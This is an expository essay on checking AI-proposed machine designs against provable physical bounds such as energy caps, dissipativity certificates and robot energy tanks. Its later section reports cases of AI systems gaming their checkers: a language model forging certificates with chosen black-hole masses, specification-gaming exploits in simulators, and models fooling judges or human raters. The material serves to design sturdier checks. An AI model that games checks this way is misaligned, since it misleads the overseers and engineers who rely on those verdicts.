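Under the second law of thermodynamics, an engine running between a steam pipe at 400 kelvins and air at 300 kelvins can turn at most a quarter of the heat into work. The limit is far stricter for small temperature differences. If 20 kilograms of aluminium cool from 20 °C to 0 °C in surroundings at 0 °C, they give off 360,000 joules of heat, but no machine could get more than about 12,600 joules of work from it. The second law therefore tightens a cap on motion or electricity but not a cap on heat, since heat can harm people without being turned into work, as it does in a fire.

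### Why clever designs cannot get around these bounds

When one part of a machine transfers energy to another inside the system boundary, the loss and the gain cancel in the total, whether the machine has three parts or a hundred thousand. The AI's choices of layout, materials and timing do not appear in that total, so an opaque design must satisfy the same energy balance as one that is easy to understand.

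Van der Schaft and Jeltsema state the general condition with a storage function S, which depends on the system's state x:

S(x at the end) − S(x at the start) ≤ energy supplied in between.

If S can never fall below zero, the system can't deliver more energy than the initial value of S plus the energy it receives. Van der Schaft and Jeltsema point out that if S has no lower limit, a system can obey the inequality and still yield unlimited energy. For example, a robot that lowers itself down a shaft gains about 20,000 joules for every 100 metres, so conservation of energy limits the total only if the depth of the shaft is specified.

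Omohundro, in an online discussion of whether formal proof can work for physical systems, illustrated the strength of such arguments with a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring. For a weight of mass m at distance x from its resting point, on a spring of stiffness k, the equation of motion is

m × a = −k × x,

where a is the acceleration. The energy of the weight and the spring together is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the velocity. Its rate of change is

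dE/dt = mva + kxv = v × (ma + kx) = 0,

because the equation of motion makes the bracket zero. Neither term of E can be negative, so the weight never moves farther out than √(2E/k) or faster than √(2E/m). If someone pulls a one-kilogram weight out by 20 centimetres on a spring of 100 newtons per metre, E is 2 joules. The weight will never exceed 2 metres per second, in ten seconds or in ten million years.

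A simulation can't establish this, because it follows one starting position for a limited time and makes numerical errors. In the simplest method, the computer advances the weight in small steps, treating its velocity and acceleration as constant during each one. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the calculated energy of this weight grows by 1% per step and is about 21,000 times too high after ten simulated seconds. Better methods reduce the error but still cover only the cases that someone runs. The proof covers every starting position with the same energy, and it still works when complications are added. Friction, for instance, can only make dE/dt negative, so the bound holds however strong the friction is.

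### If physics is revised

These bounds are only as reliable as the physics behind them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised this objection to provably safe AI in a 2010 essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He argued that a proof about a real machine has to assume laws of physics, so its relevance might "go out the window when physics next gets revised". Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the passage in *On Controllability of AI* to help argue that nobody could prove an advanced AI safe even if it were. Goertzel was writing about the behaviour of a whole mind, but his objection applies equally to an energy cap.

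How much a revision of physical law would matter for a cap depends on its size. Suppose that an unknown process created energy inside the robot, and that this would matter once it reached 1% of the 200 MJ daily cap. The process would have to produce 23 watts, or about 1.2 watts per kilogram. Physicists have looked for unexplained heat because some proposed changes to quantum mechanics, known as collapse models, predict that random noise slowly warms all matter. Adler and Vinante (2018), in *Bulk Heating Effects as Tests for Collapse Models*, conclude from experiments near absolute zero that heating from unknown sources is at most about 10⁻¹¹ watts per kilogram. The Earth's own heat gives a similar limit. At that limit, the robot would gain less than one joule per century, about a hundred billion times less than the 1% threshold.

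*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) continued the search with an underground xenon detector and tightened the limit on one collapse model about fivefold. *A Collapse Mechanism Without Heating* (Finster and Paganini, 2025) derives a collapse model with essentially no heating, so even a correct modification of quantum mechanics might leave the energy balance unchanged.

Heat measurements alone can't rule out unknown stores of energy, because they detect only energy that matter releases spontaneously. Deuterium gives off no heat on a laboratory bench, yet fusing it releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram as burning petrol. An AI might discover another such store and the conditions that release its energy.

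Against this, Carroll argues that physicists have tested the known laws in collisions of up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle, and nuclear reactions at most about 10⁸ eV. A machine's total energy is irrelevant because the tested range is measured per particle, and a proton in a speeding bullet carries only 0.01 eV of kinetic energy. To leave the tested range, a device would have to work as a powerful particle accelerator. Omohundro relies on the same argument and adds that high-energy particles are hard to produce and quickly lose their energy in collisions. Carroll also reports that any unknown force acting over a millimetre or more must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity.

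Carroll says this is good reason for confidence but not proof, because it assumes that quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, holds at everyday energies. That assumption is well supported, but a checker that relies on it depends on evidence as well as mathematics. Omohundro therefore recommends designing systems so that people can update them when physical theory changes.

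New discoveries are more likely to invalidate a bound based on a table of known energy stores than one based on a conservation law. When physicists discovered nuclear energy, they had to add rows to the table but did not have to change the conservation law. The fission energy that the 1890 checker would have missed is less than a thousandth of uranium's mass-energy, so a cap based on mc² would have remained valid, although it would also have allowed an atomic bomb.

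## Bounds from engineering models

The materials in the pipe robot limit its chemical energy to 7,200 MJ, which is 720 million times its kinetic energy at top speed. An *engineering-model bound* can come much closer to what a device can do, because it uses equations for that device. It holds only if those equations are accurate.

Suppose the robot carries a small unit that taps the pipe so that a microphone can pick up the sound of cracks. A 0.5-kilogram hammer sits on a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. A motor with its own 100-joule battery compresses the spring. The battery's limited capacity is meant to cap the work that the hammer can do on the pipe.

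The *state* x of a device is the set of numbers that determine what it can do next. For the tapping unit, these are the compression q of the spring, the speed v of the hammer and the energy b left in the battery. The *inputs* are what software or the surroundings can impose, here the commands to the motor and the outside force on the hammer. The *supply rate* w is the power that enters through the route the cap covers. For the tapping unit, w is the outside force times the hammer's speed, so it is negative when the hammer does work on the pipe.

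Control theorists call the condition that van der Schaft and Jeltsema place on a storage function S the *dissipation inequality*. With the supply written as an integral, it is

S(x(t₁)) ≤ S(x(t₀)) + ∫ w dt,

for all allowed inputs and any two times t₀ and t₁, where the integral is the energy supplied between them.

If the motor turns at most 80% of the battery's energy into motion, a suitable storage function for the tapping unit is

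S = ½mv² + ½kq² + 0.8b.

When the motor draws a joule from the battery, the last term falls by 0.8 joules and the hammer and spring gain at most 0.8 joules, so the motor cannot raise S. Friction lowers S, and only the outside force can raise it, by at most the work that force does. With the hammer at rest, the spring compressed by 5 centimetres and the battery full, S is 0 + 2.5 + 80 = 82.5 joules.

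The exact quantity to compare this with is the extractable energy. In the theory that Jan Willems published in 1972, it is

S_a(x) = the largest value of −∫ w dt,

taken over all allowed inputs and all durations, starting from state x. *Cyclo-dissipativity revisited* (van der Schaft, 2020) gives the central theorem: S_a is finite for every state exactly when a non-negative storage function exists, and then S_a ≤ S for every such function.

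One direction follows directly from the inequality, because S is never negative. For the converse, suppose S_a is finite. One way to extract energy from a state x₀ is to steer the device to another state x₁ and then extract as much energy as possible from there. The best strategy from x₀ does at least as well, so S_a(x₀) ≥ −∫ w dt + S_a(x₁). This is the dissipation inequality rearranged, so S_a is itself a storage function.

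For the tapping unit, the bound of 82.5 joules is nearly exact if the motor really reaches 80% and friction is small. In other devices, the stored energy can be well above what anyone can extract. Keulen, Jayawardhana and van der Schaft (2026), in *On Port-Hamiltonian Formulation of Hysteretic Energy Storage Elements*, work out the case of a coil whose magnetism lags behind the current, as it does in coils with an iron core. In their model the current has to drop by 2h before the magnetic flux φ begins to fall. With an inductance L of 1 henry, h of 1 ampere and a flux of 3 webers, the three relevant energies are:

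| Quantity | Formula | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable energy | (φ − Lh)²/2L | 2 J |
| Stored magnetic energy | φ²/2L | 4.5 J |
| Least energy needed to reach this state | (φ + Lh)²/2L − Lh²/2 | 7.5 J |

All three formulas are valid storage functions, so a checker could accept any of them. A proposer whose coil exceeds a 3-joule cap under the middle formula could resubmit the same coil using the top one and pass.

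### Why a storage function is a certificate

Computing the extractable energy directly means searching through every possible sequence of inputs, of every length. A storage function avoids this search. If S is smooth, the dissipation inequality is equivalent to

dS/dt ≤ w

for every state and every allowed input. The checker needs no simulation, and it doesn't matter how the proposer found S.

The check follows a fixed procedure when the device is linear, meaning that its rates of change are weighted sums of its state variables and inputs. S and w − dS/dt are then usually quadratic. A quadratic expression is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalue, which a computer can test for a hundred variables with a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations. For the hammer and spring alone, with a friction force of d times the speed v, w − dS/dt simplifies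 to dv², which is never negative.

Polynomial equations allow a similar check. Suppose that w − dS/dt comes out as 5a² − 4ab² + b⁴, where a and b are two state variables. It is hard to see at a glance whether this can be negative, but the proposer can point out that

5a² − 4ab² + b⁴ = (2a − b²)² + a².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The checker only has to multiply out the brackets and compare coefficients. Computers can search for such sums efficiently, but some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the method misses some valid storage functions.

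The work is much harder outside these classes. Müller (2019) notes in *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* that there is no systematic procedure for general nonlinear systems. Engineers sometimes replace the true equations with polynomial approximations, but this verifies the inequality only approximately, and a strict checker would also need a bound on the error. For a design with unusual physics, the proposer would have to supply a storage function and a machine-checkable proof.

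### Adding up the parts

A part is *passive* if it has a non-negative storage function whose supply rate is ordinary power, such as force times velocity or voltage times current. When an engineer joins two passive parts, the energy they exchange cancels, so the sum of their storage functions is a storage function for the whole. Keulen and colleagues show this for their coil. When it is connected to a capacitor and a resistor, the circuit's stored energy is the sum of the coil's and the capacitor's, and the circuit can only lose energy unless a source supplies more. A checker could treat a machine with a hundred thousand passive parts the same way, one part at a time.

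Some useful parts are not passive. A generator in a power grid, for example, may fail the passivity test for slow changes in voltage and current but pass it for fast ones. In *Unifying Heterogeneous Dissipativity for Distributed Power-System Stability Analysis*, Ru, Peng and Liu (2026) give each device its own supply rate, a quadratic expression in the voltages and currents at its terminals, and use the network's wiring to add these expressions into a single matrix. If the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the total storage cannot grow, because losses elsewhere make up for any devices that would fail the test on their own.

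The researchers tested this on a network of one generator, two power converters and a load, using a separate calculation to find which control settings were stable. Certificates based on the momentary voltages and currents covered 63.9% of the stable settings. Adding smoothed versions of the same signals, which separate slow changes from fast ones, raised the share to 99.8%, and the method certified no unstable setting. So a missing certificate may mean only that the proposer searched too narrow a set of storage functions.

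Dividing the work also makes larger systems manageable. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, including 34 generators and 43 converters, the devices searched for their certificates in parallel and found a valid set by the ninth round. In a separate test on random polynomial systems, a sum-of-squares search over the whole system required too much computation beyond six subsystems. Ru and colleagues certify that a grid settles after a small disturbance, and their storage functions are not always energies in joules. A cap on a machine's energy would need storage functions in joules, but the checker would add them up the same way.

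### Robots that touch people

The most detailed energy limits for contact with people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that share a workspace with workers. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, January 2026), a review, retraces how engineers derived them. In one of the studies behind the limits, researchers in Mainz pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force at which the pressure began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice as much force, except on the face and skull. In 2025 ISO copied these limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot systems.

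The specification converts force into energy by treating the body as a spring. If a region has stiffness k and tolerates a force F, it can absorb

E_max = F²/2k.

For the chest, F is 140 newtons and k is 25,000 newtons per metre, which gives 0.39 joules, or 1.6 joules with the doubled force.

Not all of a robot's energy of motion goes into the tissue, because a person who is free to move gets pushed along. At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum then gives the energy in the tissue as ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and

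μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

combines the effective masses of the robot and of the body part. The specification uses 40 kilograms for the chest. If the 20-kilogram pipe robot ran into someone's chest at 1 metre per second, 6.7 of its 10 joules would go into the tissue, about four times the limit for a brief contact. It would have to slow down to 0.49 metres per second. If the person had their back to a wall, all 10 joules would go into the tissue and the contact could last longer, so the limit would be 0.39 joules and the highest permissible speed only 0.2 metres per second.

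Energy is a convenient quantity to limit in a jointed arm. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that the arm's energy is the same in any coordinates, whereas estimates of contact force depend on the arm's posture.

### Energy tanks

An *energy tank* is a virtual account in a robot's controller that starts with a budget in joules. The controller subtracts the work the motors do on the robot and adds back energy when the robot drives the motors, as in braking. When the balance falls to a set reserve, the controller switches the motors off or scales down their commands.

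*On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mass under a constant force. If the mass is 1 kilogram, the force 1 newton and the budget 1 joule, the budget is used up after 1.4 seconds, when the mass has travelled 1 metre and is moving at 1.4 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is then 1 joule.

If a controller holds a motor's torque constant, the energy delivered is the torque times the angle turned, so 2 newton-metres over 0.1 radians is 0.2 joules. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) note that this is exact however long the torque is held, provided the position sensor is on the motor. They added a virtual energy tank to a controller that had learned its task by trial and error in simulation. Because the tank's energy calculation depends only on torques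 and angles, people could verify the few lines of code that run it without having to understand the learned controller.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, used a tank to meet the contact limits directly. The arm gains only what the tank loses, so its energy of motion H and the balance T have a constant sum. If the controller never lets T fall below the reserve ε, then

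H ≤ H(0) + T(0) − ε.

In the simulation, the arm started at rest near a worker's chest with 5.0 joules in the tank and a reserve of 3.4, which left 1.6 joules for motion. When the worker's shoulders became the nearest part, the controller lowered the reserve to 2.5 joules, which left 2.5 for motion. The arm kept to both limits. The proof also covers someone pushing the arm. The controller deducts the energy of the push from the tank, and if the tank is already down to the reserve, it brakes the arm to remove the extra energy.

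Switching in the other direction is harder, because an arm that has 2.5 joules when a chest becomes the nearest body part must lose 0.9 joules before it touches anyone. Benzi and colleagues leave a formal proof of safety during such switches, and tests on a real robot, to future work.

They also report that the arm moved faster than the specification's speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 metres per second while respecting its energy limits. At least part of this gain seems to come from comparing limits based on different forces. The energy limits of 1.6 and 2.5 joules correspond to the doubled forces for brief contact, but the speed limits appear to rest on the undoubled forces, and doubling a force doubles the permitted speed. Another result doesn't depend on this difference. At one point the arm had to go slower than the speed limit because the movement of its other joints had already used up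 the energy allowance. A limit on the hand's speed alone would not have accounted for that energy.

The January 2026 review concludes that these limits depend heavily on what the robot can sense. For one common research arm, the average permitted speed is 2.2 metres per second if it can hit only a hand and 0.22 if it can hit a face. If the arm can't detect which body part it might hit, or whether the person is trapped against something, it must stay below about 0.10 metres per second everywhere to allow for the worst case. With reliable sensing, the same arm could often move more than ten times as fast.

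The review also finds that the specification's model may set some limits too high. The model's collision formula assumes that the person can recoil, even in the limits for slow, trapped contact, so it may underestimate the risk to someone pinned to a wall. The model estimates an arm's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. This estimate is usually high enough to be safe, but in some postures the true value is higher, which makes the computed speed limit too high.

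### Why power needs its own limit

The main criticism of energy tanks is that limiting a robot's energy doesn't ensure that it is safe. Califano and colleagues, who work on tanks themselves, warn that nothing in the basic design stops a robot from releasing a large permitted amount of energy very quickly. Putting a lot of energy in the tank makes this worse because every command then passes through unchanged until the tank is nearly empty. The robot is still provably passive, which some engineers have mistaken for proof that it is safe.

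Zanella and colleagues cite studies of head impacts in which injuries were more severe the faster the head absorbed energy. They conclude that a robot needs a limit on power as well as on energy.

Several research groups have therefore added virtual valves that restrict how fast energy can leave the tank. But a valve that limits the power of the motors doesn't limit the power of a collision. In the tapping unit, a motor delivering half a watt can load the spring with 2.5 joules in five seconds. The released spring then drives the hammer to its resting point in about 25 milliseconds, at an average of 100 watts.

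A better limit treats the hammer and spring as a system of their own, with the motor as an outside supply. If they never hold more than S_fast joules between them and the motor never delivers more than P watts, the dissipation inequality gives

E_out ≤ S_fast + P × t

for the energy released in any t seconds. With 2.5 joules and 5 watts, the hammer can deliver at most 2.6 joules within 25 milliseconds. The motor would need at least 16 seconds to pass on the 80 joules it can get from the battery, which gives someone time to press a stop button. This form of limit would suit many machines, because large stores such as batteries often feed small, fast ones such as springs and capacitors.

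Enforcing both limits in software is still difficult. The review describes a recent controller that guarantees a maximum power but can't also strictly enforce a chosen maximum energy, which makes it hard to show compliance with ISO/TS 15066. Fixed power limits can also be needlessly strict in unfamiliar surroundings.

The two limits together do not account for how concentrated the energy is. The review compares a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy, and the needle causes sharp pain while the ball causes little or none, because the needle's pressure is more than twenty times higher. The specification therefore also limits pressure, so a robot that passes with a rounded gripper may fail once it picks up a screwdriver.

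### What the model leaves out

The bound of 82.5 joules for the tapping unit assumes a motor that is at most 80% efficient. If the motor can reach 90%, the hammer can deliver 92.5 joules and the certificate is false, even though the checker's arithmetic is correct. A cautious checker would use 100%, which gives 102.5 joules and needs no data about the motor. For quantities that vary between copies, such as spring stiffness, the checker can require the inequality to hold over the manufacturer's whole tolerance range.

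Omitting a store of energy from a model can matter more than using inaccurate numbers. Benzi and colleagues leave gravity out of the equation they use for their proof, which is reasonable while the motors hold up the arm's weight. If the motors lost power and no brake engaged, a 5-kilogram section falling by half a metre would gain about 25 joules, some 15 times the limit for the chest, and none of that energy would have come from the tank. The tapping unit's model includes the battery's charge but not the energy the battery's materials would release in a fire. It also omits the pipe's contents, such as gas that a spark from the hammer could ignite.

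Wear often makes a machine weaker, since friction grows and batteries lose capacity, but it can also remove a limit. If the stop that limits the spring's compression to 5 centimetres broke and the motor could compress it by 7, the spring would store 4.9 joules instead of 2.5. Likewise, if a position sensor slipped and reported only half of each movement, a tank set to allow 1.6 joules would allow 3.2.

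The checker therefore has to work out a separate bound for each fault that the cap covers and use the largest. For the tapping unit, the results differ by a factor of about 800:

| Condition | Most energy released |
|---|---|
| Everything works, within 25 milliseconds | 2.6 J |
| The stop breaks, within 25 milliseconds | 5.0 J |
| The power limit fails | 82.5 J |
| The power limit fails and the motor's efficiency is unknown | 102.5 J |
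| The battery burns in air, at the highest rate that Larsson and colleagues measured | 2,100 J |

A proposer would prefer the top row, and one that also supplies the model can choose which faults to leave out. The figure in the top row is still useful if independent hardware enforces it. For example, a fuse that limits the motor's current keeps working when the software that runs the tank crashes.

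## How an AI-proposed design can deceive the checker

A proposer can benefit from an error in an engineering model, such as a wrong figure for a motor's efficiency, without intending to deceive. If it tries thousands of designs and keeps those with the best scores, it will keep some that are good and some that benefit from the error. Experiments published in 2026 show how such designs get past a checker and what stops them.

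### When the proposer supplies the number

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, connected a language model to a physics engine, meaning ordinary code that evaluates published equations. The model proposed a design, the engine tested it, and the model revised it if it failed. The researchers wrote ten tasks that have a solution and five that have none for each of five fields, including drone rotors, DNA strands and electronic filters.

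One of the unsolvable tasks concerned two black holes in orbit around each other, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 times that of the sun. The model had to verify that their chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that shapes their gravitational-wave signal, was 50. The formula is

M = (m₁ × m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5),

which gives 28.1, so the model should have refused. But the first version of the engine took both the masses and the claimed chirp mass from the model, and tested only whether they agreed. The model could submit two black holes of 57.4 solar masses each, whose chirp mass really is 50, and receive a certificate. The physics was correct, but it described the wrong black holes.

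The researchers ran three such tasks five times each, and the model obtained a forged certificate in 10 of the 15 trials. They then sorted every quantity into one of three kinds. The task sets *fixed* quantities, the model may choose *free* ones, and the engine computes *derived* ones from the others. The model can't change a fixed quantity or enter a value for a derived one. With the masses fixed and the chirp mass derived, the researchers saw no forged certificate in 80 trials.

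Comparing 10 in 15 with none in 80 exaggerates the difference, because 50 of the 80 trials used a wider set of tasks on which even the first version failed only 3 times in 50. On the black-hole tasks alone, under several settings, there were 19 forgeries in 45 trials against none in 45. The model has no way to submit other masses, so the zero doesn't depend on statistics. The trials only tested whether the code worked as intended, including after the researchers deliberately restored an old bug.

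More capable models may forge more often when the checker allows it. On the wider set, the first version certified two impossible designs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and none from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which never reached a verdict. These numbers are very small, and all three models are well behind current ones. Instructing the model helped less than changing the engine. Without any engine, Gemini produced a passing design for 7 of the 25 impossible tasks. Allowing it to answer "impossible" reduced this to 2, but it also refused four tasks that have solutions.

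The same division works for the pipe robot's cap of 200 MJ on the heat it can release in 24 hours:

| Kind of quantity | In the black-hole task | In the robot's energy cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The two masses | The cap, the system boundary, the list of faults, the heat released by each material and cell type |
| Free | None | The shape and material of each part, the type and number of cells |
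| Derived | The chirp mass | The mass of each material, the total heat released |

Suppose the proposer wants 3.5 kilograms of polyethylene in the robot, which would release about 160 MJ in a fire. The battery adds 75 MJ at the highest rate that Larsson and colleagues measured, so the total of 235 MJ exceeds the cap. If the proposer may enter the battery's heat release itself, it can use their lowest rate, which gives 17 MJ and a total of 177 MJ. The design then passes the check. Every figure comes from a real measurement, but the lowest rate was measured on a different kind of cell from the one in the robot. A checker that looks up the rate from the cell type in the design would reject the robot.

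The checker should calculate each part's mass by multiplying its volume by the density of its material, using the same design file that will go to the factory. If it instead reads the masses from a parts list that the proposer wrote separately, the list may show 2 kilograms of plastic when the design file specifies 3.5. The calculation can't confirm that the factory will follow the file.

The AI may supply a certificate, such as a storage function, because the checker tests it. But people have to specify the equations of motion used in that test, or the AI can choose equations that make its storage function pass.

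The words in a design can mislead a checker, as the numbers can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that their makers had not intended. In one, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each one required. The first model began to add comments listing impressive skills above simple, unrelated code, and the second model copied the list. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code. A checker of machine designs should likewise ignore a part's name and description and use only its shape and material.

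A model trained to respect a cap can still propose designs that exceed it, so the checker has to compute the total. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) trained several models to design laser pulses and penalised any pulse with more energy than a reference pulse. The trained models still exceeded that limit by an average of 0.6% to 1.6%, and for one of them the penalty made practically no difference. A checker could find every such pulse by adding up the power over time and comparing the total with the limit.

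### Errors in the simulator

Many properties of a machine are too complicated to calculate with a short formula, so engineers simulate them. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy in a day than a flat panel on the same roof. A language model wrote programs that generated the panels' positions, and a simulator calculated how much direct sunlight the panels would collect in Boston on 21 June. The model tried to improve on the programs with the best scores. The simulator divided each panel into small cells and, for every six minutes of the day, traced a line from each cell towards the sun. If the line met another panel, the simulator counted the cell as shaded.

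The first search produced designs that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. Some of their panels floated in mid-air, because the simulator modelled light but not gravity. The researchers used a coding agent, an AI that writes software, to add a connection test. The test starts at the panels that touch the ground, moves from panel to panel through shared corners, and penalises the design if it can't reach every panel.

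The next search scored well with slivers less than a millimetre across and with panels stacked almost in contact. At such small distances, rounding errors made the simulator miss that one panel was shading another, so it counted the same sunlight on several panels.

A physical-law bound would have exposed this error before anyone understood its cause. Brenner and colleagues did not use one, but it is easy to derive. The sun's rays are almost parallel. Imagine a flat screen between the sun and the panels, at right angles to the rays. Every ray that reaches a panel has to cross this screen, and the rays that do so cross it within an area A, which equals the shadow that the panels would cast on a parallel screen behind them. If the sunlight carries I watts per square metre, then

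P_absorbed ≤ I × A.

This is the robot's inflow limit with the shadow as the area. Extra panels raise the limit only if they enlarge the shadow. Reflections between panels don't raise it, because the reflected light was already counted when it crossed the screen.

Suppose two panels of 400 square metres lie flat, one a tenth of a millimetre above the other. At noon on that day the sun was 19 degrees from vertical, and the simulator's formula gives about 1,030 watts per square metre. Measured perpendicular to the sunlight, the panels' combined shadow covers 400 × cos 19°, or 378 square metres, so together they can absorb at most 390 kilowatts. A simulator that ignores the upper panel's shadow on the lower one would calculate full sun on both and report about 670 kilowatts, even after subtracting the 14% of light that each reflects.

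The energy bound can't detect a floating panel. A panel in mid-air casts the same shadow as one on a post, so its energy balance is correct. Finding the fault requires calculating forces. The connection test is weaker than a force calculation because it would pass a heavy roof that hangs from the rest of the structure by a single corner.

The bound suggests that floating does not fully explain the first designs' high scores. The panels had to fit in a box with a base of 20 by 20 metres. Brenner and colleagues give its height as 10 metres in one place and 20 in another, and the greater height allows more energy. Over the whole day, a solid 20-metre cube intercepts about 2.2 times as much direct sunlight as its base alone. A flat panel covering the base would reflect some of its light, so a structure inside the cube could collect at most about 2.6 times as much as that panel. If that was the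 panel in the comparison, a factor of four was impossible with or without supports. However, the researchers mention that some designs put panels outside the box.

The best corrected design collects about 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel, which is within the limit. The search found nothing better when allowed four times as much panel area, as one would expect near the limit, where more panels mostly shade one another.

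Errors of this kind are common in simulated worlds. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" on it over the hiders' walls. This worked because the simulator let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. The hiders learned to press a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall and disappear.

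The risk is probably greater when the simulator is itself a trained model. In another account, researchers trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found movements that kept the monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't have those effects in the real game and worked in the imitation only because they led to states where the network's predictions were wrong.

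Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in a search for new materials, described in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. They trained a generator to propose crystals that another trained model rated as stable, meaning that no known combination of crystals with the same elements has a much lower energy. An early version of the reward had no upper limit, and the generator began proposing compositions with almost no known competing crystals, for which the rating model predicted absurdly low energies. They then capped the reward and treated any crystal that appeared far more stable than its competitors as an error of the rating model.

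Without a guard against single-element crystals, the generator also repacked the atoms of single elements, for example by putting magnesium in an arrangement it does not normally take. These repackings made up 53.5% of the "new materials" in that run, and the field's benchmark accepted them. The final version penalises them and leaves a crystal unrated if it has fewer than 12 known competitors. With these guards, the benchmark counted 45.5% of proposals as new and nearly stable, up from 13.4% before training. A more accurate calculation agreed with the rating model on 63 of the 67 crystals that the researchers checked.

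Testing real hardware avoids errors in simulated physics, but the test can still miss something. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which a search program connected transistors on a circuit board to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The best circuit got a nearly perfect score without oscillating properly. It used the board's copper tracks as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals looked steady over the two milliseconds of output that were scored. For an energy cap, this means that energy was crossing the system boundary by a route that nobody was measuring.

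### Verdicts and missing checks

Even an accurate simulator is of little use if something else decides whether to accept the design. In *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed concrete buildings that had to meet structural codes for earthquakes and wind. In the standard version, a physics engine calculated how each building would respond and accepted it only if every limit held. In a comparison version, a language model made the decision instead. It was given the brief, the code limits and the design's parameters, but no results from the engine.

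Each version gave 180 answers. The language-model judge accepted 89 designs, 52 of which (58%) did not comply according to the physics engine. A stronger model in the same role accepted 72, of which 41 (57%) did not comply. The engine itself accepted 140, with no false acceptances by definition, because it also provided the reference verdicts. The stronger model was no substitute for the calculation, but the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would judge if it could see the engine's results.

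A search can also find outputs that fool the judge scoring them. Dharna and colleagues describe a project in which researchers searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model scored the answers. The search found strange texts that made the second model label safe answers as unsafe. Human judges can be fooled too. When people rated a robot hand from a single camera view, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

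Jiang and colleagues also tested the accepted buildings with *held-out checks*, which play no part in the search. Inside the search, the engine represented an earthquake by equivalent steady forces. Afterwards the researchers applied the recorded motion of a real earthquake, then recorded or realistic gusts of wind, and finally a rule about the proportions of the beams. The results for one language model, over 390 answers, were:

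| Check | Designs that passed | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine inside the search | 356 | 91.28% |
| Held-out earthquake | 237 | 60.77% |
| Held-out wind | 273 | 70.00% |
| Beam proportions | 181 | 46.41% |
| All of these | 139 | 35.64% |

Of the designs that the physics engine had accepted, 61% failed at least one later check. The beam rule, which requires the clear length of a beam between two columns to be at least four times the beam's depth, caused the most failures. The designs came from a simple search over column sizes, not from a language model choosing to evade the checks. When a building was too weak, the search first made the columns thicker, which made the beams proportionally deeper and shortened the gap between the columns. With columns six metres apart, a building breaks the rule once the columns are more than 1.43 metres thick.

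When the researchers built the beam rule into the search, the share of designs that passed the engine fell from 91.28% to 61.54%, because many had passed only by breaking the rule. The share that passed every check rose to 45.38%, and the buildings used about 10% less concrete. The beam rule was then no longer a held-out check, since the search used it.

A missing check can also endanger the machine. Dharna and colleagues report that an AI controller kept the plasma stable in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor, and the physicists asked the AI researchers not to do it again. Engineers knew not to use the coils that way, so nobody had thought to forbid it. The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils.

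Held-out checks can miss errors in a model they share with the search. Jiang and colleagues used the same model of the building's frame for both, and it assumes that the structure always springs back to its original shape. If the model is wrong for some building, the earthquake and wind checks will be wrong too. They plan to repeat the tests with an independent solver. The shadow calculation for the solar panels is a more independent check because it uses conservation of energy rather than ray tracing.

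### A design that passed outside review

Some AI-generated designs do stand up to review by outside experts. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a language model ran conventional engineering programs to shape a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine and simulate it in wind and waves. The design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, or 5,110 tonnes in all. That is 8.1% less than an existing foundation that more than 200 people had developed over two years.

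The researchers submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which sets and applies safety rules for ships and offshore structures. They sent drawings together with calculations of stability, strength, motion and mooring. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the general design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. After some refinements to the design, the society granted Approval in Principle.

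This approval means the concept meets the relevant rules and is a sound basis for detailed design. It does not replace the detailed design, inspection during construction or the final type approval. Yu and colleagues add that the effects of breaking waves would need tests in a wave tank or simulations that need a great deal of compute, and that their system doesn't yet produce plans for welding or for lifting the parts in the shipyard. A cap is just as limited, since a design can meet it on paper and still be impossible to build well.

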